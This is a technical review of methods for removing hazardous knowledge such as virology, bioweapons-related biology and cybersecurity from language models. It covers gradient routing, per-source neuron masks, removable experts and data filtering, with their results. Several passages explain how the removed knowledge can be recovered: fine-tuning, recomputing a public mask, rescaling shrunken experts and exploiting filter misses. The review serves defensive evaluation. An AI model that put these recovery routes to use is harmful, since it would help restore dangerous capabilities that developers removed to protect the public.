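GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no label. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half, including its virology, as core text. GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module for unlabelled batches.

After all the modules were removed, GRAM's average ratio on the four restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its core ratio was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99. These models had 400 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to get good results.

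Labels were missing from a random half of the data, so a module still had labelled examples of every kind of virology paper to learn from. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole categories, such as papers in another language or hazardous details within a harmless article. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a related problem, in which automated monitors have systematic blind spots. It applies gradient routing to models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. But it routes updates into adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so it can isolate only what the model learns after pretraining.

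### When removing a module is exact

GRAM's match with filtering is a measurement. With different settings it could be a proof. Four conditions are enough:

1. Batches from the hazardous domain never update the core, so $p_{as} = 0$.
2. Core batches never activate the hazardous module, so $p_{cr} = 0$.
3. The core has its own optimizer, which does nothing on hazardous batches.
4. Every hazardous document has the right label.

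Let $c_t$ stand for the core's weights after $t$ batches, together with its optimizer's running averages, and let $U$ be an ordinary training step. Under these conditions,

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} U(c_t, B_t) & \text{if } B_t \text{ is a core batch} \\ c_t & \text{if } B_t \text{ is hazardous} \end{cases}$$

Removing every hazardous batch from the training run would not change the sequence of values the core weights take. The other modules would also be unaffected, as long as no batch activates two modules at once. Deleting the hazardous module therefore gives the developer exactly the model that a run without the hazardous domain would have produced, with no need to retrain.

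The third condition is easy to overlook because common optimizers keep moving weights in the direction of earlier updates and shrink the weights slightly at every step. The core would therefore change during a hazardous batch even if that batch gave it no gradient. Partly for this reason, Roland and colleagues use separate optimizers, as Shilov and colleagues did before them. Anything else that normally depends on every batch, such as a schedule that lowers the step size over time, must also ignore the hazardous ones.

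Large-scale training creates another leak. Processors usually split a large batch into pieces, add up the gradients and make one update. If the pieces have different labels, adding their gradients together lets hazardous gradients into the core's update. Roland and colleagues consider this mostly harmless in GRAM, where the core learns from hazardous batches anyway, but it would break the proof. In their largest runs, they prevent this by freezing the weights that each piece may not update.

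GRAM, as trained, does not meet the first two conditions. With $p_{as} = 0.5$, half the virology batches update the core. Training also drew virology batches at three times their normal rate, so the core learned from roughly 60 million tokens of virology, more than one full pass through the collection. The model still scored low on the removed domains, presumably because the module was active during those updates and had already learned much of the material. With $p_{cr} = 0.2$ and four modules, the virology module is also active in about 5% of core batches. What the module has learned therefore affects the core's errors on those batches, and so the core's updates.

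### What the looser settings buy

Roland and colleagues varied each setting in the story model. They first held $p_{cr}$ at 0.5 and changed how often restricted text updates the core:

| Compute ratio | $p_{as} = 0$ | $p_{as} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Kept topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Letting restricted text update the core improves the model at everything, including the topics the developer wants to remove. The intermediate values in the main experiments provide some of that improvement while keeping much of the separation.

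The other setting, $p_{cr}$, keeps the core stable when a module is switched on. With $p_{cr} = 0$ and $p_{as}$ held at 0.3, the core ratio was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on core text. With $p_{cr}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At $p_{cr} = 1$, the core came to depend on having a module active, and its ratio with every module off dropped to 0.79.

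The exact settings would therefore make the public version only slightly worse. The version for vetted users would lose more, becoming somewhat worse at the restricted domain and at ordinary text. This is only an estimate based on a very small model, and it had to be estimated because Roland and colleagues changed one setting at a time and did not report a run with both at zero.

The exact settings also conflict with absorption. A module can absorb unlabelled virology only if it is active when the model trains on unlabelled text, and then it influences what the core learns from that text. SGTM has the same problem because, although it keeps labelled biology away from the general weights, its removable weights are active for all the unlabelled articles, which were 90% of the non-biology text in the Wikipedia experiment. A developer who trusts the labels can use the exact settings and have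 a proof, but one who doesn't may remove more of the capability by allowing absorption, and must then rely on elicitation tests.

### Modules trained apart from the start

Roland and colleagues' strongest comparison method meets the conditions by construction. It first trains a model on core data alone and freezes it, then trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each restricted domain. Removing an adapter restores the frozen model, which was never trained on that domain.

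In the 800-million-parameter experiment, when the labels were complete and each model had one module on, LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM on core, kept and removed text for the same training compute. GRAM's looser settings therefore gave it no clear advantage. The adapters combined less well, and virology and the other domains all scored lower when all four adapters were active. With half the labels missing, the adapters' ratio on removed domains was 0.85, the same as for filtering, because the frozen model had trained on the unlabelled virology text. Roland and colleagues add that the small amount of restricted text favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn a much larger domain.

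Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used full-sized experts instead. Their aim was to let organisations contribute to a shared model without sharing their data, and withdraw later. The design works as follows:

1. A public model with 7 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward networks to make a new expert. The owner trains the expert on private data alongside the public model, which stays frozen.
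3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents the expert's subject. The router, which picks the experts for each token, compares the token with these lists.
4. The developer puts all the experts and their lists into one model, with no joint training.

Withdrawing a dataset requires deleting only its expert and that expert's list, because nothing else in the model has ever depended on the data. Training every expert beside the same frozen model helps them work together. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it.

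The final model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for each token, so it takes much more compute to run than the public model. Its average score on 31 tasks was 51.3, against 42.4 for the public model. An optional last step raised this to 52.4 by tuning the router on public documents that resemble each owner's data. But a classifier trained on the private data chooses those documents, so the tuned router could retain information about a dataset after its owner withdraws it. Strict deletion would require skipping this step or repeating it after each withdrawal.

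The designs differ in how they meet the first two conditions:

| Design | Does labelled hazardous text update weights that stay? | Is the hazardous module active while they learn from other text? | Exact, if labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Yes, the attention weights and embeddings | No | No |
| SGTM | No | Yes, on unlabelled text | No |
| GRAM as run | Yes, in half of batches | Yes, in about 5% of core batches | No |
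| GRAM with both settings at zero | No | No | Yes |
| LoRA adapters on a frozen core | No | No | Yes |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | No | No | Yes |

How much of a capability an exact deletion removes depends on how much of it the model also learned from public data. FlexOlmo's public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full model scored 48.5, so withdrawing the mathematics data could remove most of that ability. On writing news articles, the public model scored 76.0 without training on the news collection, and the full model scored only 80.7. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed, but a model without the news data can still write news fairly well.

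## Language models with neurons assigned to each source

Giving each body of data its own module works for a handful of domains, but the model grows with every module, and Wikipedia alone has about 6 million articles. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoid this growth by letting sources share neurons in different combinations. They designed these models, called NULLs, so that a developer can switch off any one article without retraining.

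### A mask computed from the source's name

A source is any unit that someone may later ask to delete, such as a document, a publisher or a cluster of pages on one topic. Each document belongs to exactly one source. A NULLs model divides the feedforward neurons of each layer into a backbone, which is active for all text, and a pool of neurons called sinks. In the Wikipedia experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks.

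A pseudo-random number generator picks those 100. It turns a starting value into numbers that look random but are always the same for that value, and here the starting value is the source's name. The system can therefore work out any article's sinks when it needs them, without storing 6 million lists. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\big(m(s) \odot a(h_{\text{in}})\big)$$

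where $a(h_{\text{in}})$ holds the activity of all 8,500 neurons and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the layer's last set of weights. The mask $m(s)$ is 1 for the backbone and for the sinks of source $s$, and 0 for every other neuron. A masked neuron has no effect on the output and gets no gradient. The rest of training is ordinary.

There are more than $10^{230}$ ways to choose 100 neurons from 8,000, so the masks will not run out. The masks are also independent of subject matter, so two articles about related viruses share, on average, no more sinks than an article about a virus and one about a cathedral.

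Because a user's prompt does not name a source, the system compares an embedding of the prompt with a stored embedding of each source's text and applies the mask of the most similar source. To forget an article, the developer blocks its mask, and the system uses the mask of the next most similar article instead.

### Why an article's own facts settle in its sinks

Nobody labels which facts are specific to an article. The separation comes from a training effect that the same team used a year earlier to isolate passages a model memorises through repetition. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried strict gradient routing, in which repeated texts updated one group of neurons and all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the memorisation neurons also harmed its general ability, and the harm grew as training went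 on. The team proved for a simplified network that the general neurons adapt to the memorisation neurons whenever both are active, even if the two groups never learn from the same text. Random masks weaken this dependence because any given sink is switched off most of the time.

Suppose only one article states a certain fact. Each time the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both get better at predicting the fact. About 6 million other articles then change the backbone before the model trains on this one again, and some of those changes undo the progress. Each sink is active for only 1.25% of the other articles, or about 75,000, so it keeps more of what it learned. Once the sinks predict the fact well, the loss on it is close to zero, so the backbone gets almost no further training on the fact. Training on other articles gradually erases what the backbone had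 learned about it.

A fact that many articles repeat ends up in the backbone. Each article has different sinks, so the updates add up only in the backbone, which is active for all of them.

Ghosal and colleagues analysed this effect in a network with one trained layer. In outline, after $N$ training steps, $k$ of them on the repeated passage, the support that a group of neurons gives to the passage's next word is

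$$\gamma\,\big[k\,a - \rho\,(N-k)\,b\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, $a$ is the gain from one step on the passage, $b$ is the loss from one step on other text, and $\rho$ is the share of other text for which the neurons are active. This share is 1 for shared neurons and smaller for sinks. The analysis assumes that training on other text always weakens the model's memory of the passage. That is reasonable for an isolated detail but less so for a fact that can be partly inferred from related articles.

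The 2025 design only partly separated memorised text. Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text plus some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model predicts stories it has seen repeatedly much better than new ones, and removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The method also needs consistent identifiers. In a smaller test, it still worked when 10% of the repeats carried a wrong identifier, but it isolated much less of the memorised text when half of them did.

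That design removed all the sinks before anyone used the model. NULLs keeps them so the model can still use each article's details. The masks in the Wikipedia experiment activated a much smaller share of the sinks than the 30% active in the small 2025 tests.

### Six million articles as separate sources

In the Wikipedia experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on seven passes through the encyclopedia, about 32 billion tokens in all. Each article's title served as its source name. When a training sequence contained several articles, they blocked attention between the articles so one article's words could not reach another's sinks.

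They then had GPT-5 turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. The truth ratio compares the probability of the right answer $a$ with the average for the $n$ wrong answers $\tilde a_j$:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(\tilde a_j \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a_j|}}$$

The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. The model counts as knowing the fact if the ratio is above 1. This is a lenient threshold, because the model only has to score the right answer higher than a typical wrong one.

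The standard of comparison was a model retrained without the target article, and its answers helped to sort the facts:

- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear only in the target article, and the retrained model does not know them.
- Inferred facts also appear only in the target article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway.

Barring the target article's mask largely removed unique facts, while shared and inferred facts remained. The average truth ratio was close to the retrained model's in all three groups. The retrained model's averages on unique and inferred facts mean little by themselves, because its own answers defined those groups. The evidence is that barring the mask made a model that had read the article seven times lose the same kinds of facts that the retrained model had never learned.

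After an article is deleted, the model can still infer some of its facts from general knowledge in the backbone or from the next-closest article, whose sinks are active in place of the deleted ones. Deleting the article would therefore not remove a hazardous fact that the model can infer in this way.

Ghosal and colleagues also applied gradient ascent and NPO to single articles, with up to five passes over the target article. Both methods damaged facts from related articles about as fast as they removed facts from the target. NULLs avoids most of this damage because related articles have different masks.

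### The Harry Potter books

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed a larger body of text, all seven Harry Potter novels. They trained another 1-billion-parameter model on the novels and a set of web pages, 3.8 billion tokens in total. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated each cluster as a source, with the novels as one more source. The retrained reference was a model of the same size trained only on the web pages.

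With the novels' mask on, the model predicted the novels' text and answered 200 fill-in-the-blank questions better than the reference did. With the mask off, it matched the reference on both tasks. Given the opening words of the first novel, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the mask on, and about a city council with it off. The reference probably contained some information about Harry Potter too, since the web pages are likely to mention him.

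Two attacks tested whether the knowledge could still be recovered while the mask was off. The first used automated search to find the shortest prompt that made the model reproduce a passage from the books. The model was about as hard to attack as the reference. The second fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on another part. The model relearned at about the same rate as the reference, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed NPO on an ordinary model.

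This is strong evidence of removal, but it comes from only one set of books, which are full of invented names that are rare elsewhere. A larger share of what virology papers contain would probably be stored in the backbone, because it overlaps with other biology.

### Little measured cost in ability

Ghosal and colleagues compared a NULLs model with an ordinary transformer of the same size on four tests of science questions and common sense:

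| Accuracy | NULLs | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

The differences are within the margin of error. Winogrande and PIQA have two options per question, so guessing scores 50% and the Winogrande result is almost uninformative. The two models also scored about the same on article-specific facts.

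The number of sinks per article affects learning more than forgetting. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising it from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to about 5.8 with the article's own mask on, but had no consistent effect with that mask off. Shrinking the pool of sinks made masks overlap more, so the model retained fewer facts and slightly more of them leaked into the backbone.

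### Switching a source off and erasing it

Barring a mask takes no computation, and the developer can undo it at any time. It also works for any number of sources, because the remaining articles keep all their sinks. But the weights do not change, so anyone who has them and knows the generator can recompute an article's mask from its title, and Wikipedia titles are public. The two attacks on the Harry Potter model did not test this, because the attacker left the novels' mask off. Like RMU, barring a mask therefore gives protection only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where users can't choose the mask.

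The stored embedding of the source also remains. The system computed it from the deleted text, so a developer who has to delete the data should delete the embedding too.

To remove the knowledge permanently, a developer can set the weights of the source's sinks to zero. Ghosal and colleagues describe this option but did not test it. Because articles share sinks, it also damages other articles, and their published settings are enough for a rough calculation of how much. Two articles with 100 randomly chosen sinks each, out of 8,000, have on average

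$$100 \times \frac{100}{8000} = 1.25$$

sinks in common in each layer. About 72% of all pairs of articles share at least one. Every deletion zeroes another random 1/80 of the pool, partly overlapping with what earlier deletions have already zeroed, so the expected share lost after $m$ deletions is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{80}\right)^m$$

| Articles erased | Share of the sink pool set to zero |
|---|---|
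| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

Every remaining article loses, on average, the same share of its own sinks. Losing one or two out of 100 is probably harmless, but after 55 deletions a typical article has only 50 left. Models trained with 50 sinks per article had an average truth ratio of about 1, meaning they gave right answers barely more probability than wrong ones. Results for an article that loses half its sinks after training may be better or worse.

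Erasing several thousand virology articles one by one would wipe out the whole pool, including the specific knowledge of every other article. A developer could avoid this by making virology a single source before training, as the second experiment did with the novels. Erasing it would then zero only one mask. But nobody could remove a virology article on its own, and the whole subject would have to fit into one source's sinks, so it would probably need a larger mask than an encyclopedia article.

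### Why there is no proof of deletion

NULLs fails both main conditions for exact removal of a module. The backbone, the attention weights and the embeddings learn from every document, including those later deleted. A deleted article's sinks are also active for some other articles, where they influence what the backbone learns. Roland and colleagues identify the first failure as the main difference from GRAM, which limits how much restricted data can update the shared weights. Support for NULLs therefore comes only from measurements, all on models with about 1 billion parameters.

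Deletion requests also have to match the sources that the developer defined before training. If each article is a source, removing a person's address that appears in 30 articles requires switching off the neurons for all 30, which also removes everything else that only those articles contain. Even then, the model may retain the address, because the backbone tends to learn facts that are repeated across many articles. If each publisher is a source, the developer could remove a whole newspaper but not just one reporter's articles.

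Ghosal and colleagues have not tested the effect of training a NULLs model further to follow instructions. Such training would normally update the backbone, which deletion leaves in place, and could copy facts from the sinks into it if the examples drew on those facts. The researchers suggest adding a penalty during this training to keep the backbone and sinks separate. Questions that need two articles at once are another open problem, because the system applies only one source's mask to each prompt.

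## Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after training

GRAM, SGTM and NULLs all require the developer to plan for deletion before pretraining, but most developers already have a trained model. REX ("relocating into removable experts"), the design that Jin and colleagues compared with nine approximate methods, can be applied to such a model. It adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, trains the model to use them for a hazardous subject, and then deletes them.

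### Experts and routers

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which few of the many experts process each token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every expert from the token's hidden state $x$. The $K$ experts with the highest logits process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the router computes its share of the total, $g_i(x)$, from the logits. Each of the 40 layers in Qwen3.5 has 256 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

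Experts partly specialize by subject, but without clear boundaries. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured which neurons matter most for medicine, code, mathematics and other kinds of text. In Qwen3.5, about 14% of the experts in a layer (about 35 experts) held 83% of the neurons that were important for one domain and no other. These experts also served other domains, so deleting them all would damage much more than the target subject.

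According to *GRIP* (2026), ordinary approximate unlearning often just trains the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, which leaves the knowledge in the weights.

### Copying the experts that biology relies on

REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. For biology, the hazardous text is a collection of papers that Li and colleagues assembled for unlearning, and the general text comes from educational web pages. If $f_i$ is the frequency for expert $i$, the difference is

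$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with the router's weights for them. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, and another for 12% and 2%. REX ranks the second higher because the router picks the first almost as often for general tokens as for biology tokens.

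The removable copies are the 320 added experts. They have about 1 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, based on the dimensions in AxionML's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-NVFP4*, which describes a compressed version of the model.

The experts that REX copied also stay in the model, but REX shrinks them by a fixed factor (0.5 for biology in Qwen3.5). At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

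### Two masks and two routing losses

The model then goes through a short training phase, which for biology in Qwen3.5 took 164 million tokens of biology and 109 million tokens of general text. The attention weights, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. As in SGTM, a mask restricts updates from hazardous text to the added experts and updates from general text to the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router.

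For general text, a second mask sets the logits of the added experts to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so only the original experts process that text. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade during this phase, because nothing in those experts' training reinforces it any longer.

Two extra losses teach the router where to send each kind of text. The first controls the added experts' average share of the output, $\bar z$. With the settings for biology in Qwen3.5, it is

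$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\; 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\; \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

It penalises the model if the added experts get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text.

A low average share does not stop the router from picking an added expert for some general tokens. The second loss therefore compares the highest logit among the added experts, $h_{\max}$, with the eighth-highest among the original ones, $s_8$, which is the cut-off for being picked:

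$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (s_8 - h_{\max})\big)$$

This loss applies only to general text and reaches zero when every added expert scores at least 0.1 below the cut-off. The router has to learn to keep the added experts below the cut-off on such text because the logits are masked only in this training phase. In later use of the full model, the router can choose from all the experts.

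After training, the added experts' share on hazardous biology text had risen from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. In cybersecurity, which had only 7 million tokens of hazardous text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The share on general text reached 20% in one case, well above the 2% target.

"Relocating" is a slightly misleading name. In four of the six experiments, including both with Qwen3.5, the copies had a learning rate of zero. Hazardous text trained only the router, and everything the copies held came from original experts that are still in the model. Those experts lose the hazardous knowledge only to the extent that shrinking them and training them on other text removes it.

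### Excision, cleanup and the last round of training

The developer next deletes the added experts and their router weights. In Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 81.8% to 62.9%. The remaining knowledge is in the original experts and in parts that the training phase never changed, such as the attention weights. A light version of RMU, which distorts the output of the experts in three early layers when the model processes hazardous text, then lowered the score to 32.4%.

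The model still needs training to follow instructions. The developer puts the added experts back, fine-tunes the whole model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, and then deletes the added experts again. The same run produces a full version for vetted users and a public version without the added experts.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on biology and cybersecurity in three models. The table gives WMDP scores after fine-tuning, except for the original models. The last column is the lowest score that any usable approximate method reached after the same fine-tuning:

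| WMDP score | Original model | REX, full version | REX, public version | Best approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 81.7% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 75.6% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 76.4% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 50.3% | 27.3% | 40.6% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 55.8% | 29.8% | 40.1% |
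| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 45.1% | 34.0% | 35.5% |

The public version had the lowest score in all six cases, though for cybersecurity in Gemma 4 the difference was only 1.5 points.

### Losses in ordinary biology

Removing hazardous biology also removed a lot of harmless biology. Ten of the MMLU subjects cover biology and health, and together they make up 15% of its questions:

| Score on the ten subjects | Original model | After excision and cleanup | Public version after fine-tuning |
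|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the models had lost about 20 points on these subjects and between 1.2 and 2.8 points on all the others. Removing cybersecurity similarly lowered scores on MMLU's four computer-science subjects by 15 to 23 points. It also lowered Gemma 4's score on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, but fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

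Jin and colleagues see the losses in biology as a sign that excision removes knowledge rather than suppressing answers, since RMU alone left these subjects almost intact. They may be right, but a medical student using the public version would still get worse answers. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with harmless questions close to the removed topic. These questions would measure this loss more directly than MMLU.

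### What the added experts contribute

Deleting any 320 experts might lower a model's score, so Jin and colleagues tried deleting random ones. After Intern-S2's training phase for biology, when it scored 79.4% on WMDP, they deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer. The score averaged 78.9% over five random selections. Deleting the added experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, and MMLU scores were about the same either way. The number of deleted experts therefore does not explain the drop. But randomly chosen experts process few of the biology tokens, so a stricter control would delete the eight experts per layer that the unmodified model relies on most for biology.

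Another experiment on the same model left out parts of the training phase:

| Parts used in training | WMDP biology after excision, before cleanup |
|---|---|
| Gradient mask only, as in SGTM | 68.4% |
| Gradient mask and mask on the logits | 70.2% |
| Gradient mask and routing losses | 65.9% |
| All of them | 64.3% |

The routing losses seem to help most, and the logit mask helped only in combination with them. These are small differences between single runs, and in every version most of the knowledge stayed in the general weights. SGTM's rule works better in pretraining than in REX, because REX applies it long after the general weights have learned the subject.

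Zhou and colleagues' findings suggest that excision is only partial because REX copies eight experts per layer, while the neurons important to a single domain are mostly spread over about 35.

Putting the added experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, but most of that rise probably comes from knowledge elsewhere in the model. Jin and colleagues cite this larger figure as evidence that the added experts store the knowledge. Yet deleting the same experts before the cleanup had lowered the score by only 18.9 points, compared with the 48.4 points gained by restoring them. In Gemma 4, restoring the experts added 37.4 points, while deleting them before the cleanup had removed only 6.0. RMU distorts the output of experts in three layers, and the restored experts let biology tokens bypass those distorted experts and reach later layers that the cleanup never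 changed.

### Fine-tuning before or after excision

The most informative experiment compares different orders of the same steps. Every round of fine-tuning used the same 250 million tokens:

| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
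| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning with the added experts back in and excising them last | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Cleanup looks far more effective than excision before fine-tuning, but less effective afterward. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the excised and cleaned Qwen3.5, its score returned to 63.0%, almost exactly where excision alone had left it. The same happened with Intern-S2. In both models, fine-tuning apparently removed the effect of the cleanup but not that of excision. In Gemma 4, it removed about 60% of the cleanup's effect.

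Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model without the added experts, one with excision and one without. The difference between the two versions' scores is the architecture's lasting contribution. In biology it is about 16 points for each of the three models. In cybersecurity it is 7.6 points for Qwen3.5, 8.8 for Intern-S2 and 1.9 for Gemma 4.

Deleting the added experts after fine-tuning gives a much lower score. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which keeps sending biology-related tokens to the added experts during fine-tuning. Those experts therefore receive the related updates, and deleting them removes the updates too. Another possible reason is that the model already processes biology well with the added experts in place, so fine-tuning does little to repair the experts that RMU distorted. Under either explanation, the protection depends on the added experts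 being present whenever anyone trains the model.

People who download the public version will not have those experts. If they fine-tune it, their situation resembles the experiment that ended at 63.0%, so that figure is a closer guide than 42.8% to what they could recover. The match is not perfect, because they would start from a model that had already been fine-tuned once. But that model relies on the same cleanup, and nothing would divert the new updates away from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging released models in general by what a well-resourced group could extract from them through fine-tuning, rather than by how they behave on release.

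Even 63.0% probably underestimates what someone trying to recover the knowledge could achieve, because Jin and colleagues' instruction data left out life science and their fine-tuning took only 500 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning to try to restore knowledge that had been filtered out of its models' pretraining data. Expense is unlikely to deter attackers, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

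In cybersecurity, the models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned after excision scored about 36%, compared with 51% to 59% originally. That is more encouraging, but again the researchers were not trying to teach the models the missing subject.

The relevant score for a developer that runs the public version on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it is 42.8%. The developer can use REX to serve vetted and ordinary users from a single training run, as with GRAM, without pretraining a new model.

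### What relocation can certify

A developer can prove that the released file does not contain the added experts. This is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the original weights learned biology throughout pretraining and most of them remain in the file. Deleting a GRAM module could be exact under strict settings because hazardous text never updated the core, whereas in REX hazardous text had already updated the original weights before the experts were added.

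REX also lets hazardous text influence the remaining weights again, because it uses that text to train the router's weights for the original experts, choose which of those experts to shrink, and guide the cleanup. The public model therefore does not match any model trained without the hazardous text, and Jin and colleagues had no such model to measure the difference against. Producing one would mean pretraining a model of the same size on filtered data, which REX is meant to avoid.

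The evidence for removal is therefore a set of test scores, and most of the initial drop comes from the least reliable step, the RMU cleanup. Excision and cleanup together lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 50.8 points. The cleanup accounted for 30.5 of those points, and ordinary fine-tuning restored all 30.5. RMU has the same weakness when used on its own. Without RMU, the excised model keeps about two-thirds of its original margin above guessing.

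Excision has held up better, but only against fine-tuning on general instructions. Part of its effect comes from shrinking the experts that REX copied. An attacker might be able to reverse some of that by scaling the experts back up, which this kind of fine-tuning does not test. Even a proof that the information was gone would not show that the model resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it very quickly.

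Added experts could support a real proof of removal, as LoRA adapters and FlexOlmo's experts do, if the hazardous material were new to the model and the developer froze all the existing weights, including the router's. If the model already has the knowledge, REX can make it harder to recover, provided the original weights have never been public. The original weights of Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 are public, so anyone who wants the biology that REX removed can download them.

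## When the data is gone but the capability remains

Exact unlearning gives the developer the model that the retain set alone would have produced. For any test score $s$, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D), F))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s(\mathrm{Train}(R))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness of training. A perfect deletion lowers the score to the retrained reference's level and no further. The equality also holds when $s$ is the score after an attack, such as 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on virology papers, so the model is exactly as easy to attack as the reference.

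A developer can delete every document on a list, prove that they were deleted, and still have a model with the hazardous capability. The list may be incomplete, the remaining documents may imply the missing facts or teach the same skill, or someone may later give the model the information.

### Documents that a filter misses

To delete a subject, a developer first has to find the documents about it, usually with a classifier. Suppose the classifier catches each relevant document with probability 0.95, and a certain fact appears in ten documents. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one document slips through is

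$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a fact appears in 50 documents, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 92%. To lower that chance to 1% for a fact in ten documents, the classifier would have to catch 99.9% of such documents.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a classifier tends to catch or miss similar documents together. If it always treats the ten documents alike, it has a 5% chance of missing all ten and otherwise misses none. On average it still misses half a document, the same as with independent errors. If a model needs several repetitions to learn a fact, scattered misses do little harm, and the main danger is that the classifier overlooks a whole category.

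A catch rate measured on test documents may also not hold for the real corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. It ranked them by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are actually harmful. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, gave the best score, 0.96, just ahead of a small fine-tuned model at 0.94. But adding the large model as a second filtering step slightly increased the score on harmful questions of the model trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

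Even a document that belongs in the retain set can contain a little of what the developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. It picked up basic French because some of those documents quoted a sentence or two of French. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case with the image generator CommonCanvas. Its training images all had Creative Commons licences, so they included no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of the images were people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

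### Facts that other documents imply
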